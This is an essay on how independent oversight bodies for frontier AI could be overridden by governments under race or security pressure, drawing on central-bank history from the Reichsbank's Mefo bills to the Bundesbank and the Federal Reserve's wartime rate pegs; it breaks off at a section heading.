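# Independent AI oversight under race pressure and national-security override

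## What independence means and how governments override it

Most democracies give some decisions to public bodies that the government does not control. Central banks set interest rates, nuclear regulators license reactors, and watchdogs inspect the intelligence services. Such overseers can examine, restrict or report on what others do with a powerful instrument or technology. Legislatures make them independent because ministers facing an election or a crisis have reasons to decide these matters badly. Ministers have also overridden them, often during war, rearmament or an emergency, when an overseer's refusal is most inconvenient.

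In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), companies would submit each model for review up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying it in the United States.

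Suppose that body exists, and on day twenty-five its testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. They ask for two more months. The president's advisers reply that a Chinese laboratory is six weeks behind and that a delay would help China. Whether the model is released depends partly on the law and partly on how much trouble the government will accept to get its way.

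### What makes a body independent

Independence is the legal and practical ability of an overseer to decide against the wishes of the government of the day. Most of the careful thinking about it comes from central banking. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, lists three attributes: control over the instruments that the legislature has delegated, job security for the people who decide, and a budget that does not need political approval every year. The Federal Reserve passes this strict test, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which most lawyers would call an independent agency, fails it because Congress votes on its budget annually.

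Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, split central bank independence into ten legal measures and asked 87 respondents, mostly central bank governors and general counsels, how much each one matters. Their treatment of job security is the most useful part for designing an AI overseer. They count a chief executive as independent only if the law provides both a meaningful term of office and protection from removal at will. A seven-year term does not secure an official's job if the president can dismiss them at any time. The usual remedy is removal protection, a rule that an official may lose the post only for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct. The US Supreme Court ruled on such protections in 2026.

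Appointment rules also matter, because a politician who fills every seat may have no reason to dismiss anyone. Tucker wants members to serve long, staggered terms and a second institution to approve each appointment.

Independence also depends on who can give the overseer orders, and about what. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer separated goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence. A contract with the government fixed its goals, and the bank decided how to reach them. Tucker thinks an unelected body should have only instrument independence.

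The wording of an AI overseer's statutory objective therefore matters a lot. An overseer required by statute to block models that give novices material help with mass-casualty weapons can cite that duty in a dispute with the government. If its objective is to "promote safe innovation and American leadership", the government can cite that objective to argue for release.

Independent AI oversight also requires access to the models. A central bank can change its interest rate without anyone's cooperation, but a testing body needs companies to let it examine their models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Without a right of access, even an overseer with perfect job security could judge only what a company chose to show it.

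### Independence on paper and in practice

Scores based on statutes miss much of what protects independence. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, told a Bank of Japan conference in May 2026 that independence rests on norms as well as laws, including the norm that a policy disagreement is not grounds for dismissal. *Challenges to independence* (Kohn, 2026) calls legal protections alone "insufficient" because they also need political support and courts that respect them.

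Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*. They collected 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, read the press coverage of the doubtful ones, and picked out those with a political motive. In countries where most changes were political, long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above the official target. Where political changes were the norm, the gap was more than two points. Scores for legal independence showed no such relationship.

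One case is India in 2016. For two decades, every governor of the Reserve Bank had received a two-year extension after a first three-year term. Raghuram Rajan left after his first term, following weeks of public attacks. Protection against removal would not have helped, because nobody removed him, but a single long term might have.

The pattern relies on a few countries, since in four emerging economies at least three quarters of the changes were political, and classifying motives from newspaper reports takes judgement. Statutes also seem to help. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* and found that reforms that strengthened legal independence improved monetary discipline, though the larger reforms took longer to have an effect. But a government can often get its way by a method that the law does not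 cover.

### Six routes of override

An override is any act by which a government defeats an overseer's decision or stops the overseer from deciding. A government can do this in six ways, and the examples below are all invented.

- *Dismissal* removes the people who decide. The president fires the director the morning after a testing period is extended, and the acting director clears the model by evening.
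- *Instruction* leaves them in post and tells them what to decide. The commerce secretary orders the overseer to close every review within ten days, whatever the testers have found.
- *Bypass* moves the decision to another body, or to a legal power that the overseer does not control. The defence department declares the model a military system, and its release no longer needs the overseer's consent.
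- *Secrecy* keeps information from the overseer, or keeps the overseer's findings from anyone who could act on them. Officials classify the test report, so Congress never learns that the model failed.
- *Starvation* leaves the overseer without the members, staff or money it needs to act. The president leaves three of five seats empty, the board falls below its quorum (the minimum number of members it needs in order to act), and nobody can lawfully vote for more testing.
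- *Dependence* leaves the overseer's powers intact but makes them unusable without a crisis that the government will not accept. The air force already plans its operations with a model that the overseer could suspend, and the overseer does not dare.

Dismissing an overseer draws public attention, but starving one can pass for months as a backlog in appointments, and dependence may build up without anyone intending to harm the overseer. The best-known form of dependence is fiscal dominance, in which a government's need for finance determines monetary policy whatever the central bank's legal powers. Secrecy deserves particular attention in AI because a body that tests frontier models will quickly produce findings with security value. Nguyen and colleagues want the rules for classified findings settled before the first one arrives, arguing that security designations "expand when left undefined".

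### Raising the price

Lawmakers can protect an overseer in two main ways. Entrenchment places a rule where an ordinary majority cannot change it, such as in a constitution or a treaty. An override clause lets the government overrule an independent body, but only by a set procedure.

Tucker accepts override clauses under certain conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. The power must be explicit in statute, and a government that uses it must tell the legislature and the public. He also rules out suspending independence during a disaster without a formal and visible legal measure. A government can still get its way under such a clause, but it has to do so openly.

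Both devices work by increasing the political, legal and economic damage a government suffers if it overrides an overseer. The economist Susanne Lohmann formalized the idea in 1992 in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. In Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it can dismiss the banker only at some harm to itself. In ordinary times that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker sets policy as the banker thinks best. In an extreme shock, the banker sees that dismissal has become worthwhile and gives way before being dismissed. Lohmann regarded this as a merit because the public gets credible policy most of the time and flexibility when it matters most.

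A simplified version for AI (not Lohmann's own) applies this to testing. Suppose the government wants *g* days of testing and the overseer imposes a longer period of *d* days. The government's loss from the extra delay is *k*(*d* − *g*)², where *k* measures how harmful it thinks delay is, and its loss from overriding is *c*. It will override only if *k*(*d* − *g*)² is greater than *c*, so the overseer can impose at most *g* + √(*c*/*k*) days of testing without being overridden.

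Suppose a government wants 5 days of testing and an overseer wants 30. With *c* at 400 and *k* at 1, the overseer can insist on at most 25 days. If alarm about a rival then raises *k* to 4, the limit drops to 15. The overseer has lost ten days of testing without anyone amending a statute or dismissing an official. A record with no overrides may therefore mean that the overseer is strong, or that it has learned when to give in.

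The penalty for government interference also comes from different sources in different fields. In Warwick Business School's *Why central bank independence matters* (2026), Paul Fisher, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, describes how investors fear inflation when a president attacks the Federal Reserve, and long-term borrowing costs can rise as a direct result. AI safety has no comparable market that would react the same day if a government cut a test short. The penalty would have to come from courts, legislators, allies or resignations, all of which are slower.

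### Why central banks are the model, and war the test

The standard argument for independent central banks is that politicians cannot credibly promise low inflation. Once people have set wages and prices based on that promise, the government can cut interest rates to create a short boom, which is especially tempting before an election. People learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without the boom. Leaving interest rates to someone who cares more about inflation and does not face voters makes the promise believable.

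Tucker insists that this commitment problem, not expertise, justifies insulation. He argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that experts could simply publish their advice and let politicians decide.

Testing AI models presents a similar problem. A government may sincerely promise that no frontier model will be released untested, then decide to make one exception when a rival announces something impressive. Developers who expect the exception have less reason to prepare for the test.

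The fit is poor in other respects, though. Tucker would delegate only where the goal is clear, public preferences are settled and the instruments reliably work. An AI overseer would find it harder than a central bank to show that it had been right. Inflation figures are published, but there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", in the words of Nguyen and colleagues, and a certificate may not describe a system that its developer has since changed.

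Some researchers dispute the standard account even for central banks. Kern and Seddon (2020), in *The Politics of Reversing Central Bank Independence*, argue that independence largely reflects the power of governments' lenders. Lenders want a bank that won't erode the value of their loans by printing money, and when they lose their leverage, governments take back control. If that is right, a well-drafted statute matters less than whether someone powerful outside government would be harmed if the overseer lost its independence. It isn't obvious who that would be for AI.

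War puts the most strain on the arrangement, and it is also why several central banks exist. William III's government set up the Bank of England during the Nine Years War, when it needed to rebuild the fleet after the defeat at Beachy Head, according to *History of central banking*. Poast (2014), in *Central Banks at War*, finds that central banks let governments borrow more cheaply for war by making lenders more confident that a default would be punished. A government at war therefore badly needs the instrument that the overseer controls, and its public is ready to excuse emergency measures. In the small model above, *k* rises and *c* falls.

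Ukraine is the best recent example. From 2014 its central bank adopted the modern features of independence, including an inflation target and a floating currency. According to *Monetary policy in times of war* (Burban, Diev and colleagues, 2024), the bank's work was wholly subordinate to military aims after Russia invaded in February 2022. In the first half of that year it financed as much as half of the public deficit. Inflation reached 26.6 per cent in October.

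The bank had described the measures as temporary from the start and publicly announced each purchase of war bonds. It ended the financing at the start of 2023, and by May 2024 inflation was down to 3.3 per cent. This is encouraging, but the bank had help that others may lack. The International Monetary Fund supported the change, and foreign aid of 38 billion dollars in 2023 covered much of the shortfall. Race framing, which presents AI development as a contest with China that a country must win for its security, creates the urgency of war with no comparable source of relief and no obvious end.

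### The case for letting governments override

There is a serious argument that the president's advisers should win a dispute with an overseer, because an elected government is responsible for the country's survival and an overseer is not. Fisher, who spent years inside an independent institution, writes that no public body can or should be completely independent in a democracy. Voters can remove a government that misjudges a threat, but as Tucker stresses, they can't remove officials they never elected. He would not let those officials make large choices about values.

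Few choices are larger than weighing a small chance of a catastrophe at home against a small chance of falling behind a hostile power. The testers in the opening example know what the model can do, but they probably have not seen the intelligence on the Chinese laboratory, and nobody has asked them to weigh it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought it "indefensible" that central banks could overturn a government's decisions, even though much less is at stake in setting interest rates.

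Overseers also get things wrong. Kohn believes the Federal Reserve's 2020 policy framework contributed to its slow response to inflation in 2021. Debelle and Fischer compared the disinflations of the early 1980s and found that Germany, whose Bundesbank was famous for its independence, lost about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each point of inflation it removed, while the United States lost about 1.8 per cent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent. A safety body that is blamed for every accident but never for delay could easily make a similar mistake by accepting too much delay to prevent accidents.

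However, this argument supports only an override that the public can see. If the government's claim to decide rests on answering to voters, voters have to know that it decided. A published order under an override clause meets that condition, but leaving board seats empty or classifying a test report does not. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, want governments to be able to sanction a central bank that misses its objectives, which is different from punishing one for meeting them at a time that is inconvenient for the government.

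The harder disagreement is about who decides whether there is an emergency. The government has the relevant intelligence, but it also gains from declaring an emergency. Mistakes in either direction may be permanent, because no one can recall published model weights or undo a lost war.

The record of actual overrides is more informative than general arguments, which won't settle the matter. For each override, the useful questions are which route the government used, what the law provided at the time, who was worse off as a result and how, and whether the overseer kept its powers, its staff, or only its name.

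## The Reichsbank under rearmament and the Bundesbank that followed

The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank from 1876 to 1945, was legally independent of the government when it printed the money for the hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923. It was still legally independent ten years later, when it began secretly financing Hitler's rearmament. The independence of the Bundesbank, which became West Germany's central bank in 1957, rested only on an ordinary statute, but other countries came to treat the bank as the model of an independent central bank. The laws governing the two banks explain only part of the difference in how they behaved.

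### Independence that changed nothing

Under the Bank Law of 1875, the chancellor headed the Reichsbank and could give it orders. *In Search of the Reichsbank* (Simon Mee, 2019) counts only two occasions before the First World War when a chancellor did so. The gold standard limited the bank more tightly, because it required the bank to hold reserves, mainly gold, worth a third of the notes it issued.

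In 1914 the government got round that limit without repealing it. New loan bureaus, subsidiaries of the Reichsbank, issued notes against collateral that included the government's own war bonds. The Reichsbank could count those notes as if they were gold. By the end of the war the money supply had grown fivefold.

When Germany wanted a pause in its reparations payments, the Allies demanded an autonomous Reichsbank in return. The Autonomy Law of 21 May 1922 removed the chancellor as head of the bank and let its directorate, the board that ran it, set monetary policy without instructions. Within weeks, the Allied reparations commission complained that the law put no ceiling on the bank's lending to the government. The directorate could decide for itself whether to lend and how much.

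The Reichsbank kept granting the state credit. The bank's president, Rudolf Havenstein, blamed the inflation on reparations and believed that cutting off credit would bring down the state. He also saw himself as a civil servant whose first duty was to the state. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, the government paid the region's workers to resist, and the Reichsbank printed the money. On 11 November, a one-kilogram loaf of bread cost 428 billion marks.

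The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl is more forgiving of Havenstein in a collection edited by Brechtken and Loose (2024), *From the Reichsbank to the Bundesbank*. He argues that the bank could not realistically have opposed the government during the Ruhr conflict, because nationalists would have accused it of stabbing the country in the back. Once the government gave up the campaign in September, the bank announced a date in November after which it would buy no more Treasury bills, and it kept to that date. This is a fair defence of Havenstein but a weaker defence of the Autonomy Law, because the bank used its independence only after the emergency had passed and people's savings were gone.

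Havenstein's job security, which he had never used to refuse the government money, even made matters worse. By the autumn of 1923 the chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, wanted him out because few people would trust a new currency issued under his name. But the law gave the government no way to remove him, and Havenstein refused to leave before 1924. He died in office on 20 November 1923.

### The foreign guarantee of 1924

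The Bank Act of August 1924 dealt with these faults. It capped the bank's lending to the government at a small sum and required reserves of gold or foreign exchange worth 40 per cent of the notes in circulation. A general council of seven Germans and seven foreigners chose the bank's president. Germany's head of state could reject the council's candidate twice but had to accept the same person if the council chose them a third time. One of the foreign members could stop the printing of notes if the note issue broke the rules.

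Few central banks have had stronger legal protection than the Reichsbank had under the Dawes Plan. Because that protection was part of an international settlement, a German government could not easily repeal it without damaging the country's credit. But the foreign members sat on the bank's council because of reparations. When the Young Plan rearranged the payments in 1929, it removed them, abolished the post of the official who could stop the printing of banknotes, and gave the head of state a veto over the appointment and dismissal of directors.

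The bank was also losing support at home. Hjalmar Schacht, who succeeded Havenstein, used his independence to campaign against elected governments. In December 1929 he attacked the government's finances in an open letter that reached the newspapers before the chancellor. He then demanded a budget law in return for his help in raising a loan, and the finance minister resigned in protest. The Social Democrats, who had long supported the bank's autonomy, now accused Schacht of running a second government.

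Schacht resigned in 1930. His successor, Hans Luther, twice refused to finance job-creation schemes during the Depression because he feared another inflation and wanted reparations settled first. After the early 1920s had shown that an independent bank could be too obliging, Luther's refusals suggested that it could also be too strict.

### Hitler changes the president, then the law

Hitler replaced the Reichsbank's president before he changed its statute. In March 1933 Luther left for the German embassy in Washington and Schacht returned as president. Schacht is said to have replied "Any amount, my Führer" when Hitler asked what the bank could contribute to job creation and rearmament.

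A law that took effect in October 1933 abolished the bank's general council and let the head of state appoint the president after hearing the directorate's opinion. The government still had no legal power to instruct the bank, but it had little need for one with Schacht in charge. In August 1934 he also became economics minister. A guideline of the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel, barred central bank heads from being ministers, so the government called his ministerial post temporary.

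Mee cites the historian Simone Reinhardt to explain the change in Schacht. According to Reinhardt, Schacht thought a central bank needed independence in a democracy full of spendthrift politicians but could do without it under a dictator who took sound advice, and he expected to be the one giving it.

A law of February 1937 placed the Reichsbank under Hitler's authority and gave him the formal power to instruct it. This largely confirmed what had already happened, as he had barely needed that power in the previous four years.

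### How Mefo bills worked

The 1924 limit on lending to the government was still an obstacle to paying for weapons. Schacht avoided it by using bills of exchange, an ordinary form of trade credit. A seller draws up a bill that requires the buyer to pay a fixed sum on a future date, and the buyer signs, or "accepts", it. If the seller needs cash sooner, a bank can "discount" the bill, which means buying it for slightly less than its face value. The Reichsbank could not lend freely to the government but could discount trade bills, so Schacht's scheme made government debt look like trade debt.

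1. An arms firm delivered its goods to the state. In place of cash, it drew a bill on a company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Society for Metallurgical Research), or Mefo.
2. Mefo accepted the bill and so became the debtor. It did no metallurgical research. It was a shell with one million reichsmarks of capital from large industrial companies, and Reichsbank officials on secondment signed on its behalf.
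3. The firm sold the bill to a commercial bank or to the Reichsbank, which had promised to buy Mefo bills for cash at any time. The government guaranteed the debt.
4. The bill nominally fell due after three months, but the parties could renew it for up to five years. The firm had its money, and the government had a medium-term loan.

The scheme depended on the Reichsbank's promise, because Mefo eventually owed about twelve thousand times its capital and no sensible banker would have held its paper without a guaranteed buyer. The promise also slowed the inflation. Many firms and banks kept the bills because they could cash them at any time and earned interest in the meantime, at a rate Ritschl puts at 5 per cent.

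The bills also hid the rearmament, which broke the Treaty of Versailles. They did not appear in the budget or the official statement of government debt, and a foreign analyst could not identify them in the Reichsbank's published accounts. This adds an awkward case to the six routes of override, because the overseer itself ran the bypass and kept it secret.

Mefo bills totalled about 12 billion reichsmarks by the spring of 1938, when the government stopped issuing them. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, estimates that they paid for about half of weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936. The historian Roger Moorhouse also gives a share of roughly half, but a lower total of 10 billion. His *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* puts arms spending at 1 per cent of GDP in 1933 and 20 per cent in 1938. Ritschl reports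 an estimate that Mefo bills made up around 70 per cent of German debt, presumably meaning new borrowing, in the years they were issued.

The method predated Schacht. Under Luther, the Reichsbank prepared government paper disguised as commercial bills, and in 1932 the last governments of the Weimar Republic used it to pay for public works during the depression. The purpose was humane, but the practice left Hitler's government with a tested way around the lending limit.

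The bills may well have been legal. Wilhelm Vocke, who sat on the directorate at the time, disliked them but defended their legality at least three times after the war. The law regulated the form of a loan, and the bills took the correct form. An AI statute could fail in the same way if it required testing before a company releases a model to the public. A government in a hurry could have a contractor run the model for its agencies and claim that this was not a release.

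### The memorandum of 7 January 1939

Germany reached full employment in 1936. After that, extra government spending mostly pushed up wages and prices, which the government tried to hold down by decree. Schacht wanted to stop issuing Mefo bills and repay the existing ones, and he threatened to resign. The government repaid a few. On 2 January 1939 Hitler asked Schacht for more Reichsbank credit.

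Five days later the whole directorate signed a confidential memorandum to Hitler, now among the Nuremberg trial documents (Schacht, 1939). In its opening pages the directors declared their loyalty. They wrote that only new armed forces could make German foreign policy successful, and that the Reichsbank had therefore financed much of the rearmament "in spite of the inherent dangers to the currency". They called the extra spending on the takeover of Austria and the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region that Germany had annexed the previous autumn, "a matter of necessity".

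They complained that the spending had not fallen afterwards. Currency in circulation had risen by about 1.7 billion reichsmarks in the five years to March 1938, and by about 2.9 billion in the next ten months, not counting the notes needed for the annexed territories. The bank had no gold or foreign exchange left. About 3 billion reichsmarks of Mefo bills would fall due in 1939, and the government could not pay them.

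The directors were most worried about the Mefo bills that the Reichsbank did not own. It held about 6 billion reichsmarks' worth, and banks and firms held another 6 billion. If the finance minister borrowed from those banks, they would raise the money by cashing their bills at the Reichsbank, which had promised to pay. The government could therefore make the Reichsbank print money without ordering it to. The Reichsbank was dependent in the sense used earlier, because its directors could still refuse a new loan but could not break their promise to cash the bills without a banking crisis.

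The memorandum ended with four demands:

- Public bodies should spend only what they could raise from taxes, or from loans that did not disturb the capital market.
- The finance minister should regain full control over public spending.
- The government should make its wage and price controls work.
- The Reichsbank alone should decide how the government used the money and capital markets.

None of the four mentions armaments, although nobody could have met the first without cutting them.

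Investors were becoming reluctant too. On 10 January Schacht telegraphed Hitler that the public had not bought 415 million of the 1,500 million reichsmarks in the latest government loan, despite special propaganda. That news might have restrained the government if Germany had had a free press and a free bond market.

Hitler dismissed Schacht on 20 January, along with the vice-president, Friedrich Dreyse, and another director, Ernst Hülse. Walther Funk became president of the Reichsbank and remained economics minister. Vocke and a younger director, Karl Blessing, had to press for their release and left in February. Hitler also signed a decree that ended what remained of the bank's legal autonomy, but his officials kept it secret because they feared the public's reaction.

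The government published the change as the Reichsbank Act of 15 June 1939, which put the bank under Hitler's instructions, let him appoint and dismiss the directors at will, and replaced majority voting with decisions by the bank's president alone. The reformed banking law also let the Reichsbank back new notes with unlimited amounts of government debt. *Government Expenditure and Banking Developments* (Nathan, 1944) called this provision "the key to German war finance" and noted that the 1924 Act had been written to prevent this. The bank's holdings of bills more than trebled between 1932 and the outbreak of war, by which time they were mostly government paper, and then quadrupled by the end of 1943.

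### Did Schacht resist?

At Nuremberg in 1946, Schacht said that the directors had written the memorandum to get themselves dismissed. Hülse similarly recalled Schacht telling the directorate, after the Munich Agreement of September 1938 gave Germany the Sudetenland, that war now looked inevitable and that they would have to force their own departure. Normally only the president and vice-president signed the bank's letters, but all the directors signed the memorandum as a signal to Hitler.

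The letter gives Schacht's account little support. It contains no moral objection and no warning against war, and in it the directors boasted of having "gladly cooperated to attain the great goal". Schacht may have disguised his real reasons because he was writing to a dictator. But Emil Puhl, a director who stayed on, swore in 1945 that Schacht had grown more and more anxious to get out of a risky situation he had created himself. Puhl had his own reasons to shift blame, since a court later imprisoned him for his part in handling looted gold, but his version fits the letter better than Schacht's.

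Schacht's treatment after his dismissal doesn't look like the punishment of an opponent. In his *Letter to Schacht* (1939), Hitler offered him the "warmest gratitude" and linked his name permanently with "the first epoch of the national rearmament". Schacht stayed in the cabinet as a minister without a department until 1943, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hjalmar Schacht*. The Reichsbank paid him until 1942, according to political economist Pavlos Roufos's *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* (2024). He later had contacts with the conservative resistance and spent the last months of the war in concentration camps because of them.

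His acquittal does not settle the question. He was charged with helping to plan aggressive war. The case depended on proving that he knew of Hitler's plans, and the International Military Tribunal decided that the prosecution had not done so beyond reasonable doubt. A German court then classed him as a major offender and sentenced him to eight years' hard labour, but he won his appeal in 1948. When another German court cleared him in 1950, TIME's *GERMANY* called it his fourth acquittal.

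The fairest reading is that Schacht resisted inflation. He had put the bank's credit behind rearmament and objected when rearmament threatened the currency. That was his job as a central banker, which makes him a problematic example of independent oversight. An overseer with a narrow task may object only when the harm reaches its own field, and by the time Schacht objected, he had already given the government the credit it needed.

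### Starting again in 1948 and 1957

The Bank deutscher Länder (Bank of the German States), set up in 1948, again owed its independence to foreign governments. The American and French authorities wanted a decentralised system, partly modelled on the Federal Reserve, while the British zone had kept a central structure. The compromise was a bank that took directives from an Allied commission but not from German politicians. Ritschl calls it "perhaps the most independent central bank in German history". Vocke became its dominant figure. A 1951 law ended the Allies' power to direct it, and the Germans then argued for six years about a permanent replacement.

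The Bundesbank Act of 1957 gave the new bank the task of safeguarding the currency. Section 12 made the bank independent of government instructions and required it to support the government's general economic policy, but only as far as this was compatible with that task. Section 13 required the bank to advise the government on important monetary questions. It also allowed ministers to attend meetings of the bank's council and propose motions, but not to vote. They could ask the council to postpone a decision for up to two weeks, after which the bank could go ahead.

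This gave the government the right to be heard and to impose a short delay, which was much weaker than an override clause. Governments appear never to have formally used the power to delay.

The rest of the Act made the bank hard to capture. The federal government nominated the directorate, normally for eight-year terms, but most seats on the council that set interest rates belonged to the heads of the regional central banks, whom the states chose through the upper house of parliament. A chancellor who wanted a compliant majority would have needed help from state governments, and the opposition usually controlled several of them. The Act also capped the bank's short-term loans to public authorities, which the 1922 law had not done.

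The German constitution required a federal central bank but did not mention independence, so a simple majority in parliament could have ended the Bundesbank's independence. Only the treaty that created the European Central Bank later protected the German model from repeal by a simple majority.

### Four conflicts

The first big fight came in May 1956, when the Bank deutscher Länder raised its main interest rate by one percentage point to 5.5 per cent, with the support of the economics and finance ministers. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who faced an election the following year, told an audience of industrialists in Cologne that the guillotine would fall on ordinary people and that the bank answered to nobody. Much of the press took the bank's side. The increase stood, and parliament wrote the bank's independence into the Act fourteen months later.

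In 1967 the pressure came from an ally, the United States, which was short of gold and had been linking the presence of its troops in West Germany to help with its balance of payments. Blessing, by then the Bundesbank's president, wrote to the Federal Reserve promising not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold. According to Brechtken and Loose's collection, he later alluded to political pressure and criticised his own weakness. Section 12 protected him from instructions from Bonn, but not from the pressure created by West Germany's reliance on American soldiers for its defence.

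In February 1990, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered East Germany a currency union, just after the Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, had called the idea premature. The bank then recommended converting most East German marks at two to one, but the government chose one to one for wages, pensions and a limited amount of savings. The government had the authority to decide where the German mark was legal tender, so Kohl broke no rule. Pöhl resigned in 1991. The bank could still set interest rates, and by July 1992 it had raised its discount rate to a record 8.75 per cent to contain the inflation that followed the currency union.

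The 1997 conflict was about the budget. Germany risked missing the deficit limit for joining the euro, a limit it had insisted on. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed revaluing the Bundesbank's gold, which the bank valued in its books at far below the market price, and using the profit that year. The bank's council objected publicly at the end of May. Within a week the government agreed that the money would not count towards the 1997 deficit.

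The bank won in 1956 and 1997, when the dispute was over its own rates and accounts. It gave way in 1967 and lost in 1990, when the government or an ally could present the matter as one of national unity or defence. People who cite the Bundesbank as proof that a good statute can resist political pressure are usually thinking of the disputes over rates and accounts.

### Why an ordinary statute held

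One reason is that the government rarely needed the bank's money. The currency reform of 1948 wiped out most domestic public debt, and the London agreement of 1953 greatly reduced what West Germany owed abroad. Ritschl concludes that public budgets posed no serious threat to the currency for the next two decades, which made the bank's job "comparatively easy".

Rearmament even helped the West German central bank. In the mid-1950s the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, built up budget surpluses of about seven billion marks, much of it for weapons the new army had not yet bought, and left the money on deposit at the central bank. The Reichsbank had created money to pay for arms in the 1930s, but now taxpayers provided it in advance, and keeping it at the central bank took it out of the economy. The Bundesbank's law never had to withstand a demand like the one Hitler made in January 1939.

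The other reason is that attacking the bank was bad politics, as Adenauer discovered. Many Germans had lost their savings in 1923 and again in 1948, and had good reason to want someone to guard the currency. Mee argues that the bank's leaders also tried to influence public opinion with what he calls "monetary mythology", a version of history that left out the inconvenient parts.

In this version, politicians had twice ruined the currency and honest central bankers had tried to stop them. It left out that the Reichsbank was independent during the hyperinflation and again when it helped deepen the Depression. Opponents of the bank's autonomy could have used both facts in the debates of the 1950s. This version also presented the 1939 memorandum as heroic. Mee traces the account to Nuremberg, where Schacht's lawyer presented the directors as men who had said no to Hitler and called Vocke as a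 witness. The story that Hitler shouted "This is mutiny!" on reading the memorandum reached the public through Vocke, who said he had heard it from someone at the finance ministry. Newspapers repeated it for years.

The story protected individuals as well as the institution. Blessing joined the Nazi party in 1937 and represented the Reichsbank at the meeting that imposed a one-billion-reichsmark fine on Germany's Jews. He later attended 30 of the 38 gatherings of a circle of businessmen and officials around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. When journalists raised this in the 1960s, he could point to his signature on the memorandum.

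Mee makes a strong case for where the story came from, tracing it from the trial transcripts to the bank's press office. The story's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. Low inflation would have won the bank supporters under almost any account of the 1930s, and families had their own memories of the hyperinflation of 1923. But the bank's publicity and those memories are compatible explanations for its support. Ritschl also finds that from the 1950s the bank invoked the trauma of inflation to resist demands for easier money. An AI overseer would have no such memory to appeal to unless there had already been a disaster.

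Roufos goes further than Mee and attacks the ideal of independence. After German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, the Bank for International Settlements asked the Bank of England to move £5.6 million of gold from the Czech central bank's account to the Reichsbank's, and the transfer went through the same day. When the head of the French central bank proposed a protest, Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, replied that it would be wrong to put political pressure on the Basel bank. Norman was defending independence, and as a result Hitler got the gold. Roufos is too sweeping in treating this case as typical of the doctrine, but it does show that an institution can be free from political interference and still serve an aggressor.

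The Bundesbank eventually paid for a thorough investigation of its own past, which began in 2017. The summary it published in 2024 describes Schacht as a committed supporter of the regime. The Bundesbank no longer needed the legend by then, because the European Central Bank had been setting Germany's interest rates for 25 years.

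## The Federal Reserve in war and the theory of fiscal dominance

Unlike the Bundesbank, which never had to pay for a war, the Federal Reserve gave up control of interest rates to help pay for the Second World War. It regained that control in March 1951, while American soldiers were fighting in Korea and the president was describing the emergency as the greatest the country had ever faced. The years it spent without that control are the standard American example of fiscal dominance.

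### The fixed rates of 1942

Between the end of 1941 and the end of 1945, the US Treasury's debt rose from $58 billion to $276 billion. The Treasury wanted to borrow cheaply, and it did not want investors to wait for better terms. In June 1941, Emanuel Goldenweiser, the Fed's head of research, had suggested that the government offer 2½ per cent on long-term debt and promise not to go higher during the emergency, so that nobody would gain by waiting.

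*Managing the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s* (Garbade 2020) traces the idea through the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides the Fed's purchases and sales of government debt. By mid-1942 every type of Treasury debt had a fixed rate: ⅜ per cent on 13-week bills, ⅞ per cent on one-year certificates, 2 per cent on ten-year bonds and 2½ per cent on the longest bonds. These were roughly the market rates of that spring. Garbade found no sign that anyone had tried to work out which rates would suit a war economy.

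Fixing the interest rate on a bond means fixing its price, because a buyer who pays less for the same future payments earns a higher return. Each regional Reserve Bank therefore offered to buy unlimited quantities of 13-week Treasury bills at the price that yielded ⅜ per cent. The Treasury auctioned new bills every week, selling $100 million at a time in late 1941 and $1.3 billion by 1945. Securities dealers agreed to bid for at least the full amount on offer, and the New York Fed's trading desk agreed to buy whatever they could not resell.

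Long-term bonds normally pay more than bills because their prices may fall before they mature. The Fed would not let bond prices fall, so a 2½ per cent bond was almost as safe as a bill and paid more than six times as much. Investors bought bonds and left the bills to the Fed, which held three quarters of them by late 1945. Its total holdings of government debt had grown from $2.25 billion to $24.26 billion in four years.

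Because the Fed bought Treasury bills at a fixed price, it could not choose how many to buy, and so it lost control of the money supply. When it buys a bill, it pays by adding to the reserves that commercial banks keep with it, and banks with more reserves can lend more. As Humpage's *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* (2016) explains, the Treasury could expand bank reserves just by issuing more bills than the public wanted to hold. The Reichsbank had been in much the same position after it promised to cash Mefo bills.

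Fed officials had never meant the bill rate to last the whole war. They asked the Treasury several times to let it rise, the Treasury refused, and they complied.

### Asking the Treasury's permission

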